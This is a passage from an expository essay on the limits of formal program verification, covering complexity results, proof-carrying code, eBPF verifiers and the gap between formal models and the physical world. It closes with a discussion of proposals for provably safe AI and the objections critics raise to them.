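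Pressler also says that the difficulty appears in many real-world cases, and quotes Schnoebelen, who calls it "an empirical fact" that systems with short descriptions are no easier to check than others. However, Schnoebelen's examples are types of problem, such as reachability and equivalence, which theorists classify by their hardest inputs. They are not a sample of the programs people write. Pressler accepts that some properties of some programs are easy to verify, and ends by calling for empirical research on real programs and their bugs.

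### The difficulty of finding short proofs

There is also an exact result behind the claim that nobody can automate finding proofs. Deciding whether a given statement has a proof at most n symbols long in an ordinary formal system, such as set theory, is NP-complete if one measures time against n rather than the number of digits in n.

A "yes" answer is quick to check, because a proof checker can verify the proof. The problem is also as hard as satisfiability. The statement "some choice of values makes the formula F true" has a short proof if such a choice exists, consisting of the values and a step-by-step evaluation of F. Otherwise the statement is false, and a system that proves only true statements contains no proof of it.

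Kurt Gödel raised the question in a letter to John von Neumann in 1956, fifteen years before Stephen Cook stated the problem of P versus NP in its modern form. He asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine. He could show only that it grows at least in proportion to n. He thought that if it grew no faster than n or n squared, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

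If P and NP are different, no algorithm can find a proof for every statement that has a proof of length n in time polynomial in n and the length of the statement. This is the precise sense in which finding proofs is hard to automate. This hardness does not prevent a machine from proving a famous conjecture, because a single conjecture, like a single program, has no complexity class.

Some correct programs may have no short proof of correctness. Pressler cites a 1979 theorem by Cook and Robert Reckhow about formulas that are true for every choice of values. A proof system with short proofs of all these formulas exists if and only if NP and coNP are the same class, and most theorists believe they are not. For a correct program that runs each line at most once, "this program never fails" translates into such a formula. So if NP and coNP differ, every proof system lacks short proofs of correctness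 for some of these simple programs.

### What is proved and what is conjecture

The reductions between satisfiability, verification and proof search have been proved. Concluding that an NP-complete problem has no fast algorithm also requires P and NP to be different, which is still a conjecture. Even if that conjecture is true, it rules out only algorithms that are fast on every input.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that it had become the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis had a proof. He advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Scott Aaronson had been more hopeful a week earlier, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quoted him as feeling for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ "is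 not far".

OpenAI and Anthropic had just proved the algebraic counterpart of the conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent, which is calculated like the determinant of a matrix but with every minus sign changed to a plus. The determinant can be computed efficiently, but the new theorem shows that the permanent cannot be computed efficiently using only additions and multiplications. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that the result does not resolve P versus NP.

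Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. Even if they are equal, verification might still be impractical because, as Basu and Sabin note, the proof might not supply a usable algorithm. Aaronson mentioned in *NP-complete Problems and Physics* (2019), during a discussion of his talk, that theorists now often publish algorithms with running times like n^30. Such an algorithm counts as fast, but it is slower than trying all 2^n combinations until n reaches about 240, and at that size neither method would ever finish.

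Other conjectures about hardness have recently turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n^2 and n^3 steps respectively. After decades without a lower exponent for either problem, theorists hypothesised that none exists and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude discovered, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent for 3SUM reduces the number of steps by less than 2 per cent, ignoring constant factors that they call enormous.

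This does not affect NP-hardness, because both problems were already in P. The hypotheses were about which power of n is necessary, whereas P versus NP is about whether any fixed power is enough for NP-complete problems. The reductions also remain valid. Theorists had reduced 3SUM and shortest paths to a third problem to show that it was hard. When the third problem turned out to be easier than expected, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for the other two. Likewise, verification will remain as hard as satisfiability, whatever anyone discovers about satisfiability.

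Alman and Vassilevska Williams explained why their technique did not seem to apply to satisfiability, but other algorithms led to progress on that problem before the end of the month. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that for some fixed ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3SAT formula with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. 3SAT is the version of satisfiability in which every condition involves at most three variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms that refute the hypothesis. The exponent in their running time is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n.

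This is still very far from polynomial time. Brunner and colleagues point out that the new exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99, or any other power of n below n itself. An older conjecture, made by Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990, rules out only algorithms whose exponents stay below such a power, so it may still be true. Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under the older conjecture, with slightly smaller exponents.

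Nobody will use the new algorithms to find bugs, either. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated that, even in the most favourable case he found, a formula needs about 2^420 conditions before they beat the best earlier methods. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Impagliazzo told AFP that there would be no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

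The result does affect how sceptics should state their case. If P and NP differ, that rules out only polynomial-time methods for finding bugs. To claim that finding bugs takes exponential time, sceptics need a stronger assumption, and the usual one has turned out to be false.

For long programs, however, nobody knows a method of finding bugs that is guaranteed to do much better than trying every input. A program in which each line runs at most once is in effect a circuit. In 2019 Aaronson said that solving satisfiability for circuits with n inputs in 1.99^n steps instead of 2^n would be revolutionary, and that dozens of such barriers stood in the way of P = NP. The algorithms of October 2026 don't achieve this, because translating a program into 3SAT adds a variable for every intermediate result, and a long program has many more of those than it has inputs. Brunner and colleagues list the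 same improvement as still open even for formulas made of "or" conditions of any length, which are a simple type of circuit.

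## The reply that we can choose what to build and check proofs instead of finding them

The undecidability and hardness theorems are about methods that must work for every program in a broad class. An engineer building a pump controller needs only one program, and can usually choose among many that would do the job. Defenders of verification therefore reply that engineers should choose a program that has a proof, and that machines should check the proof rather than find it.

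### One program instead of all programs

CSER makes the first half of this reply in its response to the paper that applied computability theory to AI. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides a property for arbitrary programs, but people who build software study particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A participant in the online discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* gives the example of a program that consists only of "return 0", which plainly halts. Others who apply the argument to AI add that they need a single program that does the job and has a proof, not a classifier that sorts all possible programs into safe and unsafe ones.

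Engineers can also reject some safe programs. The proof that safety is undecidable used a tank controller that simulates some unrelated program and floods the tank if the simulation finishes. An inspector could reject that controller without knowing whether it was safe, because its author could easily write a simpler one.

For the second half of the reply, that we can check proofs instead of finding them, MIRI quotes a remark Yudkowsky made on a mailing list in September 2005. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct on its own within the age of the universe, but that a machine can verify a proof if people choose the lemmas, the intermediate statements in the proof.

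Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) explain in *Provably safe systems* that lemmas help because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with proof length. If each additional symbol doubles the number of candidates, a blind search for a 60-symbol proof may have to try 2^60 of them, or about a billion billion. Someone who knows the right lemma halfway through the proof can search for two 30-symbol proofs instead, which means about two billion candidates in all. In 2005 a person had to supply the lemma, but AI systems now find many lemmas themselves.

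Yudkowsky also pointed out that if the axioms are consistent, a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. An informal argument of ten thousand steps has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistake if each step has an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong. The main risk with a formal proof is a faulty checker, and that risk does not accumulate from step to step in the same way.

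### Designing a program around its proof

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra urged programmers to develop a program and its proof together, rather than write the program first and look for a proof afterwards. In the water tank example, suppose the designer has not yet chosen the reading T at which the pump should stop. The pump can add 2 litres before the next reading, and the level must stay below 100 litres. The proof will work if T + 2 is at most 100, so any T up to 98 is safe with an exact sensor. The designer chooses 95, which leaves 3 litres to spare in case the sensor is not exact.

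The proof for the finished controller uses the invariant "the level is below 97 litres" and assumes that the sensor is exact and the pump responds immediately.

1. The tank starts with less than 97 litres.
2. If the reading is below 95, the pump may run. It adds at most 2 litres before the next reading, so the level stays below 97.
3. If the reading is 95 or more, the pump is off. Nothing else adds water, so the level cannot rise, and it was already below 97.

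Every reading falls under one of the last two cases. So if the level is below 97 at the start of a second, it is also below 97 at the end, and it does not exceed 97 in between. The level therefore never reaches 100, however long the tank runs.

Not every true-sounding condition would have worked as the invariant. "Below 96" fails because a level of 94.5 can rise to 96.5 in a second. "Below 100" works, but it is a looser bound.

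The proof covers infinitely many possible levels without examining them one by one. Adding a display and a log to the controller would multiply its states, but the proof would hardly change if the designer made sure the new code could not operate the pump.

### Sending the proof with the program

People often run programs that they did not write and whose authors they have no reason to trust. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee wanted to let applications run their own code inside an operating system's kernel, the central part that has access to the whole machine. Their 1996 paper, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the kernel publish a safety policy and that each program come with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. They called this proof-carrying code.

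Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes the procedure in detail. The programmer supplies an invariant for every loop. A simple algorithm then goes through the instructions and produces a logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula has a proof, the program obeys the policy. For the tank controller, this formula would amount to the three numbered facts above. The programmer proves the formula and sends the proof with the program. The recipient recomputes the formula from the program that arrived, so that nobody can substitute an easier one, and then checks the proof. If someone tampers with the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the program that arrived still obeys the policy.

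One of Necula's examples is a hand-optimised assembly routine that adds up the whole numbers in a list. Its loop invariant states that one register holds the rest of the list and another holds a whole number. The proof shows that the routine reads only permitted parts of memory and that, if it finishes, its result is a whole number. It does not show that the routine finishes or that the sum is right, because the policy requires neither.

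Necula and Lee also wrote filters that pick out certain network packets. Because these filters were in hand-tuned assembly language, they ran ten times as fast as equivalent ones in an interpreted language that operating systems used for packet filtering.

Somebody still has to find the invariants, which Necula calls a very difficult problem in general and the main reason certification is hard. With proof-carrying code, the program's author does this work, and can take as long as necessary and also change the program. For example, if the author cannot prove that a program stays within the bounds of an array, adding a check before each access makes the proof easy. Necula still thought it unlikely that this approach would scale to realistic programs, and he put more hope in compilers that would produce a proof while translating the program.

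### Verifiers that may answer "don't know"

If the author supplies no invariants, a verifier can try to find them by abstract interpretation, which runs the program on sets of values, usually ranges, instead of single values. These sets may include values that never occur, but the verifier is sound only if they include every value that does.

Suppose the tank starts empty. After one second the level is between 0 and 2 litres, after two seconds between 0 and 4, and so on. After 49 seconds the range includes every level from 0 up to, but not including, 97 litres. Another second adds no new levels, so the verifier has found the invariant without help.

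Some ranges would keep growing forever, such as that of a counter that is never reset. To be sure of finishing, the verifier must at some point jump to a larger range. If it jumps to "any level at all", it cannot prove the tank safe and must report "don't know", because that range includes 150 litres. If it first tries the limit in the specification, "below 100", the proof succeeds, because a level in that range is always still in it one second later. Much of the skill in designing these tools is in choosing the jumps and the kinds of set.

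Linux uses abstract interpretation to check small programs that users load into its kernel through eBPF. The Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab describes this verifier as the most widely used abstract interpreter in the world. It has to establish quickly that a program terminates and accesses memory safely.

The verifier rejects some safe programs, and Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a proposal to the Linux developers, gives an example. A program applies two operations to the binary digits of a random number, and the result is always either 0 or −134. If the result were −136, the program would read a register that it had never set, which is forbidden. The verifier's ranges are too coarse to exclude −136, so it rejects the program.

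Under Sun's proposal, the kernel would send the exact question to a solver outside the kernel, which would return a proof, 715 steps long in this example. The kernel would check the proof and then continue its analysis. In tests, the extended verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that the existing one had rejected. This requires trusting a checker of about 5,000 lines of code, but not the solver, which can have more than 500,000.

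*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a design closer to Necula's. A tool outside the kernel finds the loop invariants. The kernel checks only that each one holds when the loop begins, that every pass preserves it, and that it is strong enough to justify each memory access. Early results are good on larger programs, where the existing verifier must explore many paths, but the prototype handles only a subset of eBPF. The designers also have to write a safety policy that can keep up with changes to the kernel.

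Developers do not always insist on soundness. According to *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024), tools that analyse programs without running them are usually built to solve practical problems, not to prove anything. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes "soundy" tools, whose designers give up some soundness to handle large programs. These tools find many bugs, but passing their checks does not prove a program correct.

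### Why checking is fast, and who checks the checker

A formal proof is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of a fixed set of rules. A checker goes through the list once and compares each line with the rule and earlier lines it cites, so a proof with twice as many lines of similar length takes about twice as long to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a Metamath checker, written in 300 lines of Python, that can check any proof in ZFC in time proportional to the proof's length. Sun reports that his checker takes about three seconds for an eight-megabyte proof.

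Checking a proof is fast only if the rules are simple. In some proof languages, a single step can stand for a long calculation that the checker must repeat. Necula started from a language in which checking could take exponential time for this reason, and designed a restricted version that avoids the problem. Even fast checking doesn't help if the proof is astronomically long, and some correct programs may have no short proof. The reply assumes that engineers can choose a program that has one.

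Theorem provers that are convenient to use take large steps, which makes them complicated and harder to trust. Davis (2009) built Milawa, a series of eleven proof checkers described in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, to address this problem. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to check by reading it. Each higher level accepts new kinds of step, so its proofs can be shorter. Level 11 resembles a simplified version of ACL2, an established theorem prover.

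Davis proved that whenever a higher level accepts a proof of a statement, a Level 1 proof of that statement exists. He used Level 11 to find these proofs, but using it to check the proof about itself would not have been convincing, which he compares to asking someone "Do you ever lie?" He therefore had a program translate the proofs so that Level 1 could check the one about Level 2, Level 2 could check the one about Level 3, and so on. Anyone who trusts Level 1 then has good reason to trust Level 11.

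Trusting Level 1 still means trusting its logic, its code and the computer that runs it. Davis defends the logic with an ordinary written proof and recommends repeating the checks on computers of different designs. Layers like Milawa's would not have prevented the false proof of July 2026, because the bug was in Lean's core checker, the equivalent of Level 1.

### Languages in which every program finishes

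A programming language can make the halting problem trivial by accepting only programs that halt. Rocq, formerly called Coq, includes such a language. A tank controller is supposed to run forever, but its programmer can write a function that must finish after doing one second's work, and have the system call it repeatedly. A reader commenting on the online essay *The halting problem is overstated* describes a general version of this technique for web servers, in which the compiler requires the server to keep producing its next response but not to stop.

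Harper (2014), in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems*, explains a drawback of these languages. In the simplest of them, every loop counts down by one. A programmer can find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until one of them is zero. This always finishes because the sum of the two numbers keeps falling, but the sum does not fall by one each time. The programmer can fit the method into the language by adding a separate countdown, which makes the program longer and slower. More sophisticated languages allow more kinds of loop, but each fixes in advance which arguments for termination a programmer can use.

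In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that every such language can express some tasks only with programs far longer than those in an ordinary language. Whatever factor we choose, even 2^(2^n) for a program of length n, the shortest program for some task in that language exceeds the shortest one in an ordinary language by more than that factor.

A short argument shows why, using length 2^(2^n) as the limit. Let L be a language in which every program finishes, and let P be a program in an ordinary language that works out its own length, n, runs every L program of length up to 2^(2^n) on its input, and returns one more than their largest answer. P always finishes, because it runs finitely many programs and they all finish. Its answer is larger than all of theirs, so none of them does what P does. An equivalent program in L could include copies of all those programs and add one to their largest answer,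 but it would be enormous. P can be short because it contains an interpreter for L, and Harper notes that no language of this kind can express its own interpreter.

P is an artificial program, and Harper accepts that the theorem guarantees only that some bad case exists. He uses the greatest common divisor to show that natural tasks can also be awkward. He avoids the problem by keeping the proof of termination separate from the program, as NuPRL does. The program can then be short and fast even if the proof is long. Blum's theorem is therefore a reason to prefer separate proofs, as in proof-carrying code, to a language that builds termination into every program.

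### What specialists say about undecidability

People who build program analysers treat undecidability as a practical problem, because most of the questions they care about are undecidable for programs in general. They spend much of their time devising restricted languages, approximations and time limits to avoid this problem. They also assume that people write reasonable programs, but they have no agreed definition of "reasonable". They therefore cannot prove in advance that a new method will work on the programs people write, and have to try it out.

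*User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) reports that a prover may require an invariant for every loop whose number of repetitions is not fixed beforehand, and that non-experts find these invariants hard to write. The paper attributes this to Rice's theorem and concludes that users will inevitably have to help. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem implies that no automatic prover succeeds on every program, but not that any particular program needs a person's help. Another program can supply the missing invariant, as AI systems now often do.

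The specialists' experience is compatible with the reply, since working in a restricted language is one way of choosing what to build. But their experience also shows that the choice takes effort, and how much work real proofs have taken is an empirical question. The reply is also weaker for the large amount of existing software, because hardly any of its developers designed it to be proved correct.

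### Does every correct program have a provable substitute?

*The halting problem is overstated* gives a reason to expect that useful programs will have proofs. People who write a program think it works, so they have an informal proof in mind. If they are right, a compiler could in theory check a formal version of that proof.

This describes some programmers better than others. Many people trust a program because it has passed its tests, but passing tests doesn't provide even the outline of a proof. Commenters on the essay add that "works" can be hard to define, for example when compressed music has to sound right to listeners or a game has to be enjoyable. The author agrees but replies that this has nothing to do with the halting problem, which is true, since the difficulty is in writing the specification.

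Some defenders of verification go further and conjecture that every correct program has a provably correct equivalent that needs only slightly more time or memory.

This reply is correct for many safety requirements. Any tank controller, however obscure, can be made provably safe by adding a final step that blocks the pump unless the reading is below 95, as the three-step proof above shows. If the original controller never ran the pump at 95 or more, the added step changes nothing. The step would make even the controller that simulates an unrelated program provably safe, although nobody may know whether the simulation finishes. The proof does not depend on how the controller makes its decisions, so it is also relevant to the objection that provable systems could not learn.

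The same method works whenever it is quick to check in advance whether an action would violate the specification. It also works when answers are easy to check. A program can run a fast, unproved algorithm, check its answer, and fall back on a slow but proved algorithm if the answer is wrong.

As a general claim, however, the conjecture is false. Given a set of axioms, such as ZFC, a computer can list all the programs that can be proved from those axioms to halt on every input and return a number. As in the earlier argument about programs that halt on every input, one can then write a program D whose output for input n differs from that of the nth program on the list. If the axioms prove only true statements, D halts on every input, but no program on the list does the same thing as D. So no substitute for D, however slow, can be proved from these axioms to halt on every input. Stronger axioms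 can prove that D does, but the same construction then gives a new exception.

Even when a program that can't be proved correct has a provable substitute, the substitute may take much longer to run. Suppose a program must decide whether ZFC contains a proof of a contradiction that is at most n symbols long. If ZFC is consistent, a program that immediately answers "no" for every n is correct, but we can't prove this in ZFC, because the proof would also establish ZFC's own consistency. The obvious provable substitute searches through all proofs of up to n symbols, which takes exponential time.

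### Does every true safety claim have a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the lack of a proof is itself a danger. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, not his incompleteness theorems. As they put it, any statement that is true in all models has a proof. A model here is an interpretation of the symbols that makes all the axioms true, not a description of a physical system. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have only finitely many states. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

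The completeness theorem does not support this inference, because a statement can be true without being true in every interpretation of the axioms. Take the 215-state machine that stops only if it finds a contradiction in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is consistent. The machine never stops, but ZFC contains no proof of this. By the completeness theorem, the axioms of ZFC must then have an interpretation in which the machine does stop. The "whole numbers" of that interpretation include extra numbers larger than every ordinary whole number, and the machine stops after one of these extra numbers of steps. No actual run can reach such a step, so there is no violation for an AI to find, even though ZFC cannot prove that the machine never stops.

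For computers with finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro's conclusion is correct, but it does not need Gödel's theorem. If such a computer never reaches a forbidden state, we can prove this by listing all the states it can reach, none of them forbidden, and checking that every step from a state on the list leads to a state on the list. Otherwise, some run reaches a forbidden state, so there is always either a proof or a counterexample.

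But the proof may be too long for anyone to write down, because the list may include a large share of the computer's possible states. Cleverer proofs are often much shorter, but if NP and PSPACE are different classes, no proof system has short proofs for all safe systems of this kind. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that a system is unsafe. A violation can be just as hard to find, as with a bug that appears only after 2^60 seconds.

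Tegmark and Omohundro's practical advice needs only the weaker premise that without a proof, nobody has a guarantee against a capable attacker, even if the system happens to be safe. That is a good reason to design critical systems to have short proofs.

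## The case that proofs stop at the edge of the model

The proof that the tank never overflows depends on the assumption that only the pump adds water. Suppose a builder later connects a roof gutter to the tank without telling the designer, and in heavy rain the gutter adds half a litre a second. The controller stops the pump at 95 litres, as it should. If nobody is drawing water, the level reaches 100 litres ten seconds later.

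The proof is still valid, but it assumes a tank with one inflow, and the real tank now has a second one from the gutter. Neither a faster verifier nor a device that could solve the halting problem would have helped, because the model did not include the gutter.

The objection is that a proof is about symbols, and a physical system is not made of symbols. Its best-known statements date from 1979 to 1988, and sceptics have since applied it to proposals for proving AI systems safe.

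### The model between the program and the world

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the system's designers had not foreseen. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) asked whether a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm.

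His answer was no. Designers first form a model of the problem, which leaves out most of the world, and then write both the program and its specification in terms of that model. If the model leaves out the moon, so does the specification, and a program that reports the moon as missiles can still meet it.

Mathematical methods deal with the relation between the program and the model. Smith wrote that there was no theory at all of the relation between the model and the world. He wanted computer scientists to call what they prove "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", because a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. A simulation has the same limitation, since it also runs inside a model. The only way to test whether the model fits the world is to use the system in its real setting, and Smith pointed out that a missile defence system would hopefully never be used.

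Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replied to this argument that if people knew the world only through models, they could never tell a good model from a bad one, because that requires comparing the model with the world itself. Bishop Berkeley made the same objection to John Locke's theory that we perceive only our ideas of things. Ladkin concluded that we must be able to observe some features of the world directly, such as the number of oranges in a bowl, and that a specification can refer to those features without a model in between. He added that some programs, such as one that finds greatest common divisors, are about mathematics rather than the physical world.

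The owner of the tank can count the pipes, and that gives good reason to believe there is only one inflow. But the count is not a step in a proof, and it may be out of date next week. Ladkin's reply shows that people can sometimes know that a model fits, but not that they can prove it.

### Writing the wrong specification

Even if the model is accurate, the specification can leave out something its author wants. Smith's example is a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B, whose product must equal C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification but is useless, so the author adds that neither factor may be 1. The next version returns −1 and −14, which meets the revised specification.

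Physical objects are even harder to specify. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator and specifying its temperature, power consumption, price and volume. The buyer would also have to require that it not throw things across the room when someone opens the door. A specification can also be too strict. If the temperature must always stay between 3 and 6 degrees, a good refrigerator would violate the specification once someone unplugged it.

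Translating what people want into a formal statement cannot itself be a formal step, because what people want is not a formal object. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, thought this was self-evident and were dismayed to find it controversial. They added that real specifications are long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 rates of pay. When a program fails, its developers also often change the specification in light of what the program does, so the two are no longer independent checks on each other.

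In *Fetzer*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, Crocker (2019) argues that specifications should contain far fewer errors than the programs that implement them, because they should be much shorter and are written in languages designed with safety in mind. One can also verify some properties of the specification itself. This argument works well for the tank, whose specification is a single line, but is less convincing for the railway payroll, since De Millo and colleagues say that the specification of a real system is often about as long as the system.

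Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, proving that the software met its requirements would have prevented very few of these accidents.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues were mainly interested in why anyone believes a proof. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw in it eleven years later. Mathematicians discover such errors by reading each other's proofs, restating them, generalising them and using the results in their own work. De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because verifying even a small program can take dozens of pages without "a light moment or a spark of wit". They concluded that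 verification could not increase anyone's confidence in software.

A critic replied to them in *Letter to the Editor* that they had made some excellent observations but had compared sensible engineering with the most naive view of verification. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, also thought they were largely right about how mathematicians' proofs differ from verifications.

Their conclusion has held up less well. They ruled out fully automatic verifiers and assumed that a proof was worthless unless people could read it. A proof checker can go through 20,000 tedious lines without becoming less accurate, and AI systems now write many of the proofs.

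Besides checking each other's steps, however, mathematicians ask whether a theorem is the right one, and they may notice that a definition does not capture the idea behind it. A proof checker cannot do this for a specification, so even if nobody reads the proof, somebody has to read the specification and think about what it leaves out.

### Can a proof cover a running program?

The philosopher James Fetzer thought De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In *Program verification* (1988), he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause a machine to behave in a certain way. One can prove facts about an algorithm, but only experience can show what a program will cause a machine to do. He concluded that a completely reliable general method of guaranteeing how programs perform "is not even a theoretical possibility".

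His main target was Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, who had written that one could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Barwise repeated this statement in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* in 1989, and the mathematician Richard Dudley then wrote to him that the quotation lacked the words "in any given environment". Hoare had also already made the guarantee depend on the machine in another passage, which appears in the University at Buffalo's bibliography of the debate, *Can Programs Be Verified?* Even if the program, compiler and computer had all been proved correct, he expected "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

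Fetzer's article caused an uproar. Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". The ten signatories, who included Leveson, said that no one in the field promised an absolute guarantee about what happens on physical hardware. Fetzer replied by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive. He denied having called verification useless. He argued that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance.

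Despite the insults, the two sides agreed about the logic but disagreed about how much the gap between a circuit and its mathematical description matters. According to Barwise, William Bevier and two colleagues admitted that a physical logic gate does not always behave like the corresponding mathematical function, but they considered the difference small enough to ignore. They said that anyone who denies that such descriptions are useful must also deny that physical science is possible.

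Barwise agreed with them about computers. People design computers and understand them well, so models of computers are better than most models in applied mathematics. He blamed much of the quarrel on what he called the Fallacy of Identification, which is treating a model and the thing it describes as the same object. He was less confident about the system as a whole. Even if a program carries out its algorithm correctly, the algorithm may still be wrong for the place and the people it serves. Checking that requires a model of the surroundings and the users, including what they believe and want, which Barwise thought was much harder than modeling the solar system.

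Ladkin gives Fetzer a much shorter answer, using a specification that is true whatever happens, such as "the level reaches 100 litres or it does not". Every program on every machine meets this specification, and the proof takes one step. So it is possible to verify a program that runs on real hardware.

This refutes the claim that verification is impossible in principle. It also shows that any discussion of whether a program is provable must mention a specification, which Ladkin says Fetzer failed to do. But a flooded tank and a dry one both meet this specification, so the proof is no use to the owner. Once a specification rules out some physical event, proving that a system meets it requires a premise about the physical world, and Fetzer was right that such premises rest on experience.

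### The argument applied to AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to operate only with a proof that they are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a general scheme with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that this only moves the problem, since someone now has to show that the world model is accurate enough. The speaker sees substantial gaps between the properties people care about and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. He would rather spend the effort listing the specific dangers and asking directly why each would or would not occur.

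One of his examples shows that a model can be wrong even about a computer's arithmetic. Treating the numbers in a neural network as real numbers makes verification easier, but computers round them. In the usual format, 0.1 plus 0.2 does not equal exactly 0.3. A theorem that ignores rounding may therefore be false of the network that actually runs.

Other critics compare these proposals with what engineers have achieved so far. When the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, it used a navigation system whose design engineers had checked with a tool that explores the whole state space. The check was meant to exclude design errors. It did not cover the landing itself, or a transistor that might fail on the way. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. The critics expect five limits on guarantees for AI:

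1. Guarantees will apply only to rough approximations of how a system behaves in the physical world, and only over short periods.
2. The worst threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to predict what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.
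3. Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain is about a million times larger.
4. AI will help with proofs long before it helps with models. By the time it can do both, the dangerous systems will already exist.
5. A proof about a machine does not show that the machine in front of you is the one described. Someone would have to keep inspecting the hardware, and a person using a chatbot over the internet has no way to do so.

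The second and third limits assume that a proof of safety requires a simulation of everything that could go wrong. It does not if the specification is narrower. A synthesiser can compare each order with a list of known pathogens and refuse any match, and a proof that it always does so requires no model of the human body. However, it also offers no protection against a virus that is not on the list. (Some defenders reply more generally that a model can be deliberately pessimistic instead of complete, and the two sides also dispute how much of the relevant physics is known.)

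The fourth limit is a forecast about AI that the critics made in 2024, when AI systems were much weaker. These systems now draft specifications as well as proofs, though someone still has to judge whether a draft captures what people want. The fifth limit does not depend on any forecast. However good the model is, whether a proof applies to a particular machine depends on facts about that machine, so someone has to examine it.

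### Harm to everything else

Some specifications concern only what a program does. A programmer can prove, for example, that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time, because the proof needs only the program and a description of the motors' controls.

The requirement that a program cause no harm elsewhere is of a different kind, even in a world that contains only software. Suppose the program sends a few ordinary queries to a remote database server, and the sequence triggers an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, the proof would need an exact description of the server, including the bug, and of every other system the program might reach. Forbidding the program to send anything would avoid the problem, but it would also make the program useless.

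Better verification tools would not solve this problem, because nobody's description includes an unknown bug. One could divide the work by proving that each server handles every possible query safely. The program's author would then only have to prove that the program sends only queries. But the owners of all those servers would have to prove their servers safe, and most of them run software that nobody designed to be proved correct.

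In 1985, Smith noticed the same difficulty in systems that depend on people. Since designers cannot specify human behaviour, they are tempted to specify the system's internal actions instead. They may then prove that a program raises the voltage on a certain wire, when what matters is that it launches a missile only if an attack is real.

### Where systems with proofs have failed

Cryptography has many examples, because attackers look for whatever the proof left out. MIRI describes an attack on an early version of the RSA encryption system, published by Daniel Bleichenbacher in 1998, that exploited the error messages returned after failed attempts. Other attackers work out the secret by measuring the electricity a computer uses or the radiation it gives off while it encrypts. Security proofs usually treat encryption as a mathematical function, which leaves out these physical effects.

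These proofs also depend on an unproved mathematical assumption. Rabin's theorem, for example, guarantees the security of his encryption system only if factoring large numbers is hard. "Provably secure" therefore means secure against the listed attacks, if the assumption holds.

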